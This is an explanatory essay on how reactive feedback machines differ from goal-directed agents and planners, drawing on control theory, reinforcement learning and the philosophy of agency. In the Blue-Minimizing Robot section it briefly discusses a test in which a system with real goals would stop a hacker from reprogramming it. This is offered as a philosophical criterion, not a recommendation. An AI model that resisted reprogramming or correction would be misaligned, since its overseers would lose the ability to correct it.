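# Reactive feedback machines and goal-directed agents: how they differ, and whether one can grow into the other

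## Reflexes, feedback loops, learned policies and planners

A reactive system acts on what it currently senses, sometimes together with a small internal state, and does not look ahead. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating. A goal-directed agent chooses an action for the result it expects, and changes the action when that result or its value changes. For example, a person going out to buy milk turns back on remembering that the shop shuts early.

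Reactive feedback machines and goal-directed agents both turn sensing into action, and an observer who sees only their behaviour may not be able to tell them apart. What distinguishes them? And can reactive systems, with enough parts or training, become generally intelligent, meaning able to achieve many different goals in many environments, including new ones? These questions are hard to answer partly because "reactive" can mean that a system has no memory, no world model (information for predicting how the environment will change, given an action), or no explicit goal. Five systems, ranging from a fixed reflex to a planner, are enough to distinguish these meanings.

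### A fixed reflex

A standard example in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise, it moves right from A or left from B.

The machine stores only those rules and follows the one that fits the current reading. The chapter also tabulates longer histories, such as two readings of a clean A in a row, but each history gets the same action as its latest reading alone, so the earlier readings don't affect the action.

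The machine can handle new dirt because its rules cover it, but it keeps following the same rules after a change they don't cover. If someone wires the wheels backwards, then when A is clean the machine drives into the wall, senses that A is clean, and drives into the wall again, until the battery runs out.

### A feedback controller

The vacuum cleaner's actions already affect what it senses next. A feedback controller makes fuller use of this by measuring how far a quantity is from its target value, called the set point, and acting to shrink the gap. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to an engineering textbook, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. Here the two systems are a heater and a room.

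Let T be the room's temperature, T_out the temperature outside and u the heating, measured in degrees per hour. The room obeys

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + u

so it loses heat at a tenth of the difference between inside and outside each hour. Take T_out = 0 and a set point of 20. Many household thermostats only switch on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for a proportional controller, which sets the heating in proportion to the error:

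u = k(20 − T)

The number k is the gain. The room settles when heat in equals heat out, so 0.1T = k(20 − T), which gives T = 20k/(k + 0.1). It settles at 16 degrees when k = 0.4 and at 19 degrees when k = 1.9.

The room never reaches 20 because holding it there takes 2 degrees per hour of heating, and the controller supplies none when the error is zero. The heater stays on only if some error remains. Åström and Murray (2020) show in *Feedback Systems* that, for a stable loop, the remaining error is the fraction 1/(1 + kP(0)) of the set point, where P(0) is the amount by which one unit of constant input eventually raises the output. In this room P(0) is 10, so the remaining error is one fifth of the set point for k = 0.4 and one twentieth for k = 1.9.

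A higher gain shrinks the error, and in this simple room one could raise it without limit. Most real processes respond with a lag, so a controller with a high gain keeps correcting for conditions that have already passed. Åström and Murray work through a process with three lags in series. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, but the output swings more widely as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

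The proportional controller stores two numbers, the gain and the set point, and does one subtraction and one multiplication each time it acts. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the room settles at 14 degrees with k = 0.4 and at 18.5 with k = 1.9. A heater running at a constant 2 degrees per hour, with no feedback, would hold the room at exactly 20 before the drop and let it fall to 10 after it. So the controller compensates for much of the change without measuring the outside temperature.

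### A controller with memory

Now add a term that accumulates past error:

u = k(20 − T) + k_i × (the sum of all past error)

where the sum is strictly an integral over time. While the room is below 20 the sum grows and pushes the heating up, and when the room is above 20 the sum shrinks. The only place where everything can come to rest is T = 20. With k = 0.4 and k_i = 0.05, the stored sum settles at 40 degree-hours, which supplies the missing 2 degrees per hour by itself.

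To prove this, suppose the room has settled with a constant error left over. Then the sum is still growing, so the heating is still changing, so the room has not settled. The argument requires the system to come to rest, but Åström and Murray point out that the process need not be linear or stay the same over time. The textbook chapter *PID Control* describes the accumulated term as automating a task operators used to do by hand, adjusting a constant added to the controller's output until the error disappeared.

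The controller stores two gains, a set point and one running total. The total is a single number that doesn't record when or why the errors occurred, but it still lets the controller correct for changes the designer didn't program it to expect. When the outside temperature falls to −10, the total climbs from 40 to 60 and the room returns to 20. If someone leaves a window open and the room loses heat twice as fast, the total also climbs and the room again returns to 20.

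The total doesn't record what caused the error, so it can also make the controller respond wrongly. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that the car slows down even at full throttle. The error keeps adding to the total, an effect engineers call windup. Twenty seconds later the car is back at the right speed, but the total is so large that the controller holds the throttle open, and the car overshoots and takes another fifteen seconds to settle.

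Engineers call this design a proportional-integral (PI) controller, and Åström and Murray note that it makes no predictions. A common extension adds a derivative term, which makes a crude prediction by extending the error's current trend in a straight line. Industrial controllers mostly omit this term. In a survey they cite of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers were PI and 1.9% used anything more advanced than the version with the derivative term.

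### A policy learned from reward

In all of these systems a person wrote the rule, whereas a reinforcement learning system arrives at its rule by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) defines the main terms in its opening chapter. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the goal of learning is to increase the total over the long run. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, so a state that brings little reward itself can still have a high value if high-reward states tend to follow it.

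Their running example is tic-tac-toe against an imperfect opponent. A policy here is a complete list that gives a move for every arrangement of Xs and Os. After training, the player stores this list or, for games with too many positions to list, a neural network that does the same job. The player then chooses each move by looking up the current board.

Suppose the opponent, who used to leave a corner undefended, begins to defend it. If learning has stopped, the player keeps making the moves that used to win. If learning continues, the low reward from losses changes the policy, but the player may need many more games to adjust in all the positions that the new defense affects.

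This is model-free learning, in which the agent learns a policy or the values of actions directly from experience. The player that Sutton and Barto go on to build, in their textbook's first worked example, combines this kind of learning with a little planning. It keeps a table of estimated winning chances, considers the board that each available move would produce, and usually picks the move whose board has the highest estimate. It therefore looks one move ahead, and it uses the rules of the game to work out what each move leads to.

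The term "policy" can describe a system that reacts, remembers or plans. Sutton and Barto compare a policy to what psychologists call stimulus-response rules, but also say that choosing an action may involve a long search. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from a task and the whole history of observations and actions to probabilities over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an input and acts differently for different goals.

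### A planner with a world model

Planning means comparing the predicted results of possible actions before acting. Model-based methods plan using knowledge of how the world behaves, which they either learn or start with. In tic-tac-toe, a planner would store an estimate of how likely the opponent is to make each move on each board, along with the values of a win, a draw and a loss. To choose a move, it would work through the possible continuations and pick the move with the best expected outcome.

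Once the model includes the opponent's new habit of defending the corner, the planner's choices change on every board from which play could reach that corner, including boards from which it has never lost. The planner adapts even more easily when the value of an outcome changes. If a draw now counts as much as a win, the planner replaces one number and recalculates, whereas a table of winning chances learned under the old scoring must be relearned from new games.

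Zhu describes the engineering counterpart, model predictive control. At each step the controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over some period, carries out only the first action, takes a new reading and plans again. A heating planner with the room equation and a weather forecast could start warming the room before a cold night, when a PI controller would still have no error to correct.

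A planner's weakness is that its model can be wrong. Suppose a planner uses an equation each hour to choose the heating that should bring the room to 20 degrees an hour later. If an open window doubles the heat loss and nobody updates the equation, the room settles at a little over 18 degrees. Constant heating of 2 degrees per hour would now hold the room at only 10, and the planner does better because it uses fresh readings. The PI controller, which doesn't use a model, gets the room back to 20.

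The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world which they can run ahead of events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and separates two uses of the term. Some researchers mean a compact internal representation of the present situation, and others mean a mechanism for predicting how that situation will develop. Zhu's definition is broader than either, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under that definition, many learned policies would count as containing a world model. The narrower requirement that the representation predict how the environment will change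 given an action excludes more of them and is easier to test.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

A system can lack any one of memory, a world model and an explicit goal while having the other two.

A model predictive controller has a world model and an explicit goal, expressed as an objective function to minimise. If its sensors show the full state of the environment, it needs no memory, because it can plan afresh from each reading. Under partial observability, when the current observation does not reveal the full state, it needs some memory to estimate that state.

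The PI thermostat has no world model. It does have memory, in its running total, and it has a set point that it consults whenever it acts and that anyone can change by turning a dial. (Whether a set point amounts to a goal in any richer sense is a separate dispute.)

One system without an explicit goal is a design from classical control that Zhu also covers. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of a state that the sensors show only in part. It uses a model to predict how the last action will have moved the state, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The controller multiplies the estimate by a fixed table of gains to get the action. The system therefore has memory and a world model, but while running it doesn't compare alternatives or use a measure of success. An engineer used such a measure, a penalty on errors and effort, to calculate the gains beforehand. The running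 system contains the target only as the zero point from which the state is measured.

In the examples above, an "explicit goal" is a target or measure of success that the system stores and consults when it acts. Sutton and Barto write in their *Introduction* that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, but they mean that the agent can judge its progress from what it senses, as a newborn gazelle can tell when it has fallen over. An agent that is still learning from reward meets their standard, while the finished tic-tac-toe list, with learning switched off, contains only moves and no record of their purpose.

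### Running a policy and producing one

The gains in the Kalman design and the moves in the tic-tac-toe list both came from a process that optimised for something. The process that shaped a system is distinct from what the system does when it acts.

Some industrial controllers contain both a feedback loop and a procedure that searches for good gains for it. Åström and Murray describe a tuner that an operator starts with a button. The tuner temporarily replaces the controller with a relay, which makes the process oscillate, and calculates suitable gains from the size and period of the oscillations. The search ends before the controller resumes normal operation, and from then on the controller does the same simple arithmetic as any other.

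Evolutionary methods separate the two more sharply. As Sutton and Barto describe them, a program takes many fixed policies and lets each play a long series of games. The ones that collect the most reward, with random variations, go on to the next round. No policy learns during its own run. They compare this to biological evolution, which can produce skilled animals even where the animals do not learn in their lifetimes. Planning can work this way too. A program can calculate the best tic-tac-toe move for every board in advance, save the answers and delete the model, leaving only a lookup table.

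When an agent learns as it acts, each reward may change the policy that picks its next action. Even then, Sutton and Barto say of the policy that "it alone is sufficient to determine behavior" at a given moment. Evolution, training or an engineer with a definite aim may therefore have produced a machine that only reacts. A claim that such a machine "has a goal" may refer to what it computes when it acts or to what the process that made it selected for.

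## Whether a feedback device has a goal

A thermostat stores a set point and compares the room's temperature with it, so it has an explicit goal in the thin sense of a stored target. It is less clear whether it has a goal in the way that a person going out for milk does. On one view, having a goal is just holding a quantity steady by feedback. A stricter view requires something inside the system that represents an outcome and directs a choice among options. Other writers hold that a goal is part of how an observer describes a system, so the same thermostat can have a goal as its owner describes it but not as the engineer who repairs it does.

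In this dispute, "reactive" mostly means having no world model and no look-ahead. Memory matters less, since adding a running total of past errors to a controller changes how well it holds a room at 20 degrees but hardly affects the argument about whether it wants the room at that temperature.

### The loop as the goal

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards some final condition, and argues that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and that condition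 drives the action that closes it. This removes the difficulty, because the cause of the action is the present gap.

On this definition, a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose, but a clock doesn't, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its movements don't lead towards any particular end state. In the paper, prediction is a further refinement. A cat predicts when it runs to where the mouse will be, but a machine that steers only by its present error still has a purpose. So a system can have a goal even if it is reactive, in the sense of having no world model.

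The case for this view is that feedback devices can do things other objects can't. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts a rock rolling downhill with an imaginary object that keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. People would begin to say that the second object "wanted" to reach the bottom, and the essay gives the thermostat as one of the simplest mechanisms that behave this way. An inner model doesn't guarantee better performance, since the PI thermostat coped with the open window and the planner with an outdated equation did not. If having a goal means reliably bringing about a result despite interference, the thermostat had a better claim to having one than the planner did.

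In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) writes that nature can't prepare an organism for every contingency, so it builds some organisms as "feedback control systems that pursue goals". These organisms also make informed decisions about how best to pursue a goal in the current situation, and they monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat has a feedback loop but doesn't decide how to use it.

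A second article, Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), applies the evolutionary account to AI. It proposes that the species leading to humans had a series of qualitatively different architectures for agency, and that AI designers could learn from them. Two entries in the You On AI Field Guide conflict on where the article places a thermostat. According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, Tomasello ranks a thermostat above a large language model because the thermostat connects perception, goal and action in a closed loop. The entry *Michael Tomasello* says he calls language models "stimulus-driven" and closer to a thermostat than to a living agent, which groups the two machines together. Neither entry is good evidence for the ranking.

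The feedback view implies that a thermostat has a stronger claim to having a goal than a language model that answers a single question, because the model gets no information about what its answer did and so has no feedback loop. If the same model can run a program on a computer, read the error message and try again, it has a loop too. The ranking therefore depends on how people deploy the model as well as on its design.

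Critics think the definition lets in too much. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI systems, gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching. But the thermostat only compares the current temperature with the set point, and the scheme rates it below the minimum for an agent. It calls the thermostat a "delegated system", which is something that people give a job to but that isn't an agent. Tomasello's own work supports the critics. According to *intentional agency*, a post about his book on the subject on the blog emptywheel, he describes lizards as making a chain of go or no-go decisions. They freeze when the situation changes and then respond to the new one. He contrasts this with an either-or decision, in which an animal considers more than one option at once. A thermostat makes only go or no-go decisions.

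### An inner target and a choice

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a paper on the foundations of physics, states the stricter requirement. It is concerned with the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, which means modelling the world, comparing the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one that best serves their goals. The paper adopts Russell and Norvig's ranking of agents and puts the thermostat at the lowest level. Reflex machines with a simple internal model rank above it, and a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that gets the passenger there on time ranks higher still.

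The best-known argument for separating feedback devices from goal-directed agents is a thought experiment by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera around and checks the colour values of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops and fires the laser at the place where the blue appeared, then moves on. The robot has no memory, world model or explicit goal, but anyone watching would conclude that it exists to destroy blue objects.

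Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres in front of it. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector, because it classes grey as harmless, and shoots the hologram, which has no effect. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would have destroyed the projector.

Next he fits a lens that inverts the colours, so that yellow things look blue to the camera. The robot keeps firing at whatever registers as blue, so it now destroys yellow objects. It doesn't resist the person fitting the lens, or correct for the lens afterwards by firing only at what now looks yellow.

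The example then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can observe the robot's actions but has no access to its code. Even after someone teaches the module exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot still shoots the hologram, because nothing connects the module's knowledge to the laser. A machine can therefore contain an excellent world model and still act reactively, if the model plays no part in choosing its actions.

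Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could still attribute a goal to it by making the goal more complicated, for instance by saying that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, since every new failure would require another clause. Whoever commissioned the robot had the goal of removing blue things, but the code contains only the rule they wrote.

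One reader replied in the comments that the robot is a control system. The controlled quantity is the number of blue objects, the set point is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. Laser-proof blue objects would be a disturbance too strong for the controller, as a hard frost can be for a heater. The reader added that a thermostat taken off the wall also looks like pure stimulus and response, since its switch opens when the sensor warms and closes when it cools. The device holds a temperature only in a room, where the switch affects the sensor.

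Alexander answered that nothing in the robot's program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He accepted that a thermostat is a control system and narrowed his claim about the robot. He allowed that the robot has goals on a loose enough definition, but said that they depend on context and that the robot can't reflect on them. He also proposed a test in which a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, because reprogramming would leave more terrorists alive. This test is demanding, since even a planner would fail it if its world model left out its own programming.

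The exchange ended without agreement, but it does show that a device's surroundings complete the feedback loop. The robot's rule would be the same whether or not the laser worked, and the thermostat's rule would be the same if someone disconnected the heater. Someone who defines goals by feedback will therefore look at the device together with its surroundings, while Alexander looks at the program.

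Another commenter raised a problem for Alexander's side by imagining a twin of the robot that behaves the same way. The twin models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, in which any blue cell it shoots changes colour. It measures success by how few blue cells there are, and picks the actions it predicts will leave fewer of them. In front of the hologram it does exactly what the original robot does, because its model doesn't include projectors. So failing to destroy the projector doesn't prove that a machine lacks a goal, since it may have a goal and a poor model.

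### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of optimiser in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Selection means producing options, scoring each one and keeping the best. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly proposes a candidate solution and gets a score for it before outputting a single answer. Trying one candidate does not make another any better or worse, and only the final output matters.

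A controller acts on the real system and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten paths and keep the one that hit, and every correction changes what it can still do. Its sensors provide useful readings during the flight, but by the time the full outcome is available, the missile can't change anything.

Demski places several objects on a rough scale. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but has essentially no sensors or moving parts. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but a device could do the same job with many sensors and actuators, without storing the target in any single place. Plants are somewhat similar, achieving complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. A guided missile can use a simple world model to track what it is chasing, though Demski suspects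 it steers by fixed formulas rather than by searching. A chess program is a controller within the game because it can't take moves back, but it picks each move by searching through many possible ones.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on AI systems that learn to search, counts only selection as optimisation. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. Demski observes that this would exclude a missile that has a world model, stores its objective and uses a formula to work out how to reach it. The exclusion looks arbitrary, and he thinks that systems become agent-like before they begin to search. This weakens the case for requiring a choice among options. If a formula can give the best action directly, listing the alternatives and discarding all but one doesn't seem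 to give a machine a better claim to having a goal.

The two kinds of optimisation, selection and control, can also be nested. A chess program uses selection to exercise control, and training, like evolution, uses selection to produce a controller.

Demski also notes that selection is much easier to measure. An observer can inspect the options and the scoring rule, then compare the result with a random pick. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide which other paths count as possible, and often has to guess what the controller was aiming at. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about this.

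### Goals as descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the observer a central role, distinguishing between ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. For Dennett, attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict behaviour.

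*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally short and predict about equally well. A game-playing program is easier to describe by its goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a policy network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The network is reactive in the sense that it doesn't look ahead, yet the case for describing it as having a goal is much stronger than it is for the thermostat.

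Richard Sutton takes the same position in a short essay on the definition of intelligence. He proposes that a system achieves goals if an observer can understand it more usefully in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who understands it best as something that keeps the house warm, but not for a repairman, who needs to know about the switch and the sensor. Likewise, a chess program may have the goal of winning from a weak opponent's point of view, but not from that of the programmer who knows its tricks.

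One objection is that this attributes goals too readily. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that one can explain any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing a goal. A rock, for example, may have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and Dennett's appeal to usefulness is one candidate. The paper concludes that agency is always relative to a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the system's boundary and what one counts as a meaningful goal.

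### Putting numbers on the description

If a goal is a description that predicts well, we can test how well it predicts. Orseau and colleagues do this for a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer starts with even odds on two kinds of explanation, that the triangle is a "device" or that it is an "agent". A device uses a table to choose each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and mostly takes the shortest route there. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds from the triangle's moves.

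When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds are more than a hundred million to one in favour of a device. A triangle that follows the walls also counts as a device, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" accounts for everything it does. The triangle still counts as an agent when it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 needed, because a simple table would be unlikely to get it to such an awkward spot.

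These verdicts depend on which explanations are compared. The agents in the experiment can have only balloons as goals. If "stay close to the walls" had been a possible goal, the wall-follower might have been a borderline case, like the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues find a similar dependence when the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device explanation fits better if agents can't change goals, but the agent explanation fits much better if they can occasionally do so.

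*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system has a goal with a score for how strongly its behaviour indicates one. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The score measures how strongly this behaviour indicates the goal of getting cheese.

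The method begins by working out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and assumes nothing else about it. At each level it takes the most random behaviour that gets cheese that often. It then finds the level that best predicts the real mouse, here 80 per cent, and measures how much better this prediction does than a coin toss. The measure of accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually did:

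score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal the system can't affect.

The same calculation applies to a thermostat that heats when the room is too cold and cools when it is too warm. If both cases are equally common and the goal being tested is to move the temperature towards the set point, the thermostat always succeeds and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. It can't score higher because the task provides so little evidence that its success isn't accidental. Scores add up over a series of decisions, and larger problems can provide more evidence.

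A policy's score falls when its goal is easier to achieve, as MacDermott and colleagues showed in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. They took the best possible policy for reaching a target area and made that area larger. The score for the task's own reward fell from 37.8 with one target square to 18.9 with four squares in each direction, because many more policies would now do well and success was weaker evidence of aiming. When the method searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score hardly changed. The policy kept heading for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the task's own goal.

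Whether a feedback device counts as having a goal depends on what one measures the goal over. If the goal can be defined over the device's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score. This is the mathematical version of saying that a rock has the goal of being a rock. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring goals over outcomes, not actions. A low score doesn't prove that a device has no goal, because the observer may have picked the wrong outcome.

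*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow. A thermostat might well score 1 too, since it has hardly any capability to leave unused. The scale assumes that the system has a task and measures how fully it uses its capabilities on it, so it doesn't address whether a feedback device has a goal at all.

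*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any measure could settle whether a device has a goal. A behavioural score depends on the formal definition of goals and agents behind it, and a search for goals inside a network depends on how its internal states are interpreted. The paper concludes that a behavioural score shows only how well a model fits a system. Dennett could accept this, since fit was all he asked for. It is a problem mainly for anyone who hoped a measurement would reveal whether the thermostat really has a goal. *Interrogating artificial agency*, a philosophical article, responds to the limits of each approach by proposing that judgements about whether something is an agent draw on both its architecture and its behaviour.

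### The same device in a changed environment

Scores of this kind describe behaviour in familiar conditions, where a system following a good rule can behave just like one pursuing a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when conditions change, and defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm meets this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

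The worked example is another mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, and goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse should now choose left to end up on the right. If it switches to left after having the chance to learn about the new ice, it was choosing for the sake of the result.

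Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by changing the heater so that it cools. The thermostat doesn't adapt. In the previous section's example, the proportional controller responds to a room temperature of 16 degrees by setting the heating to 1.6 degrees per hour, but the altered heater cools the room at that rate instead. The room was already losing 1.6 degrees per hour, so it now loses 3.2, and the machine cools it faster as the temperature falls. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does qualify. Similarly, most policies learned from reward won't adapt once learning is switched off, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents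 get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

MacDermott and colleagues identify a weak point in the test. It requires the modeller to separate ordinary events, such as where the mouse goes this time, from the "mechanisms" behind them, such as how slippery the ice is, but gives no rule for doing so. Whether the test finds an agent in a causal model depends on whether the model is drawn with mechanisms. A PI thermostat illustrates the difficulty. When an open window halves the lasting effect of each unit of heating, the thermostat's running total climbs, and it supplies more heat at any given temperature than it did before. If its policy is the rule that maps the current temperature to the heating, the thermostat has adapted to a change in what its actions do. But the policy has not changed if it is defined as the rule that maps all past readings to the heating.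 The thermostat cannot compensate for a heater that cools, because its total keeps growing and makes the room colder.

Changing the environment is the best way to separate the two views, though some changes don't help. Both views can explain why a thermostat copes with a cold night. They differ when a candle next to the sensor keeps it at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold. On the feedback view, the thermostat has succeeded, because its goal was always the temperature at the sensor. On the other view, a goal involves an inner picture of a warm room and a choice of ways to get one, so we would expect a system with that goal to move the candle. The robot with the inverting lens is a similar case, since it keeps removing whatever its camera registers as blue.

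The accounts also disagree about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. On the 1943 definition, the thermostat has lost its purpose because its actions now increase the error, even though nothing inside it has changed. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a goal is something a device has in itself. Those who require an inner choice would say the thermostat never had a goal, and would expect a real planner to stop calling for heat once it learned what the heater now does. Until then, a planner would go on calling for heat too, as the robot's twin goes on shooting at the hologram, so we can't tell a planner from a reflex by a single failure right after the change.

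For Dennett and Sutton, the change shows which of two previously equal descriptions is better. "If the temperature is below the command, start heating" still predicts every movement of the thermostat's switch, while "keep the temperature close to the command" now predicts the wrong ones, so the mechanical description is better over both environments. For the mouse on the ice, the goal description is better, because "goes right" fails once the mouse has learned about the worse ice, while "goes for the cheese" still predicts what it does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their score to favour goals that predict behaviour across many altered conditions over goals that happen to fit one. Psychologists run a closely related test on animals when they change what a reward is worth and watch whether the animal still works for it.

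## The view that layers of simple control are enough

If one feedback loop can hold a room at 20 degrees, perhaps many loops and reflexes, some adjusting or overriding others, could do everything that animals and people do. William Powers proposed this as a theory of how organisms work, and Rodney Brooks tried something similar in robots. "Reactive" means slightly different things in the two programmes. Powers's loops store set points, so they have explicit goals in the thin sense, but they don't predict the results of their actions. Brooks tried to do without stored goals or a central world model, though he let his robots keep a little memory.

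### Loops that adjust other loops

Powers, an American control theorist, published perceptual control theory in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He reversed the usual account, in which perceptions cause actions. He argued that an organism varies its actions as much as needed to hold its perceptions at set points. For example, a driver in a gusty wind keeps adjusting the steering so that the view of the lane stays nearly the same.

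In this theory, only the lowest loops drive muscles. Every other loop acts by changing the set points of the loops below it. One of Powers's demonstrations uses two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter holds one end, and a volunteer holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table. If the bands are identical, the knot sits halfway between the two hands, so when the experimenter moves 10 centimetres to the left, the knot is dragged 5 centimetres off the dot.

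The volunteer's response involves at least three levels of control. The highest loop compares the knot with the dot and moves the set point for the hand to the right until the two line up. A loop below it compares the felt position of the hand with that set point and turns the difference into a set point for how hard the arm should pull. The lowest loop compares the set point for pull with the tension sensed in the muscles and changes the nerve signals until the two match. The hand comes to rest 10 centimetres to the right, with the knot back over the dot.

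The bands are now more stretched, so the arm has to pull harder to stay where it is. The highest loop contains no information about this, but if the hand lags behind its set point, the middle loop still has an error and increases the pull. With a stiffer band on the volunteer's side, the hand would move less than the experimenter's and the knot would still return to the dot, so the volunteer is not simply mirroring the experimenter, though an onlooker might think so. Powers made this into a test for what an organism is controlling, in which the experimenter disturbs a quantity and sees whether the organism cancels the disturbance.

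He proposed about ten levels, with the intensity of sensations at the bottom and principles such as honesty near the top. He explained learning as a process in which the system responds to persistent errors by changing its own loops more or less at random until the errors shrink. To explain imagination, he let a higher loop receive a remembered perception in place of a real one. A system that tries out actions on imagined perceptions has begun to look ahead, which matters for the claim that simple control is enough.

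### The Mind in the Wheel

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 14-part series published in 2025 on the pseudonymous blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, revived the idea as a general theory of psychology. In this theory, each drive has a "governor", a feedback loop with an input, a comparison and an error signal. The hunger governor, for example, tracks the body's energy stores and produces hunger when they run low. Governors compete to control behaviour by voting for actions. The theory treats emotions as the governors' error signals and holds that happiness comes from correcting an error.

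Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, reviewed the series on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that feedback control in the brain is real and important, and that finding out exactly which innate drives people have should be a top priority for neuroscience and psychology. But he thinks the theory is overstated. He also doubts that the brain needs a single unifying theory, just as nobody looks for one theory of the body to explain both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood.

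Even hunger doesn't quite match the diagram of a governor. Byrnes describes a well-studied group of neurons in the hypothalamus that become more active when an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and less active in response to signals from a full gut and from fat cells. Their output affects pain tolerance, body heat production and the motivation to eat. Eating changes the inputs, so the system uses feedback, but it has no clear set point, comparator or error signal. Someone who holds a looser version of the feedback theory could accept this.

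He also objects that defenders of the theory can explain any pleasure by inventing an error that the pleasant activity corrects. For example, they could say that enjoying a view relieves a shortage of views, just as eating relieves a shortage of food.

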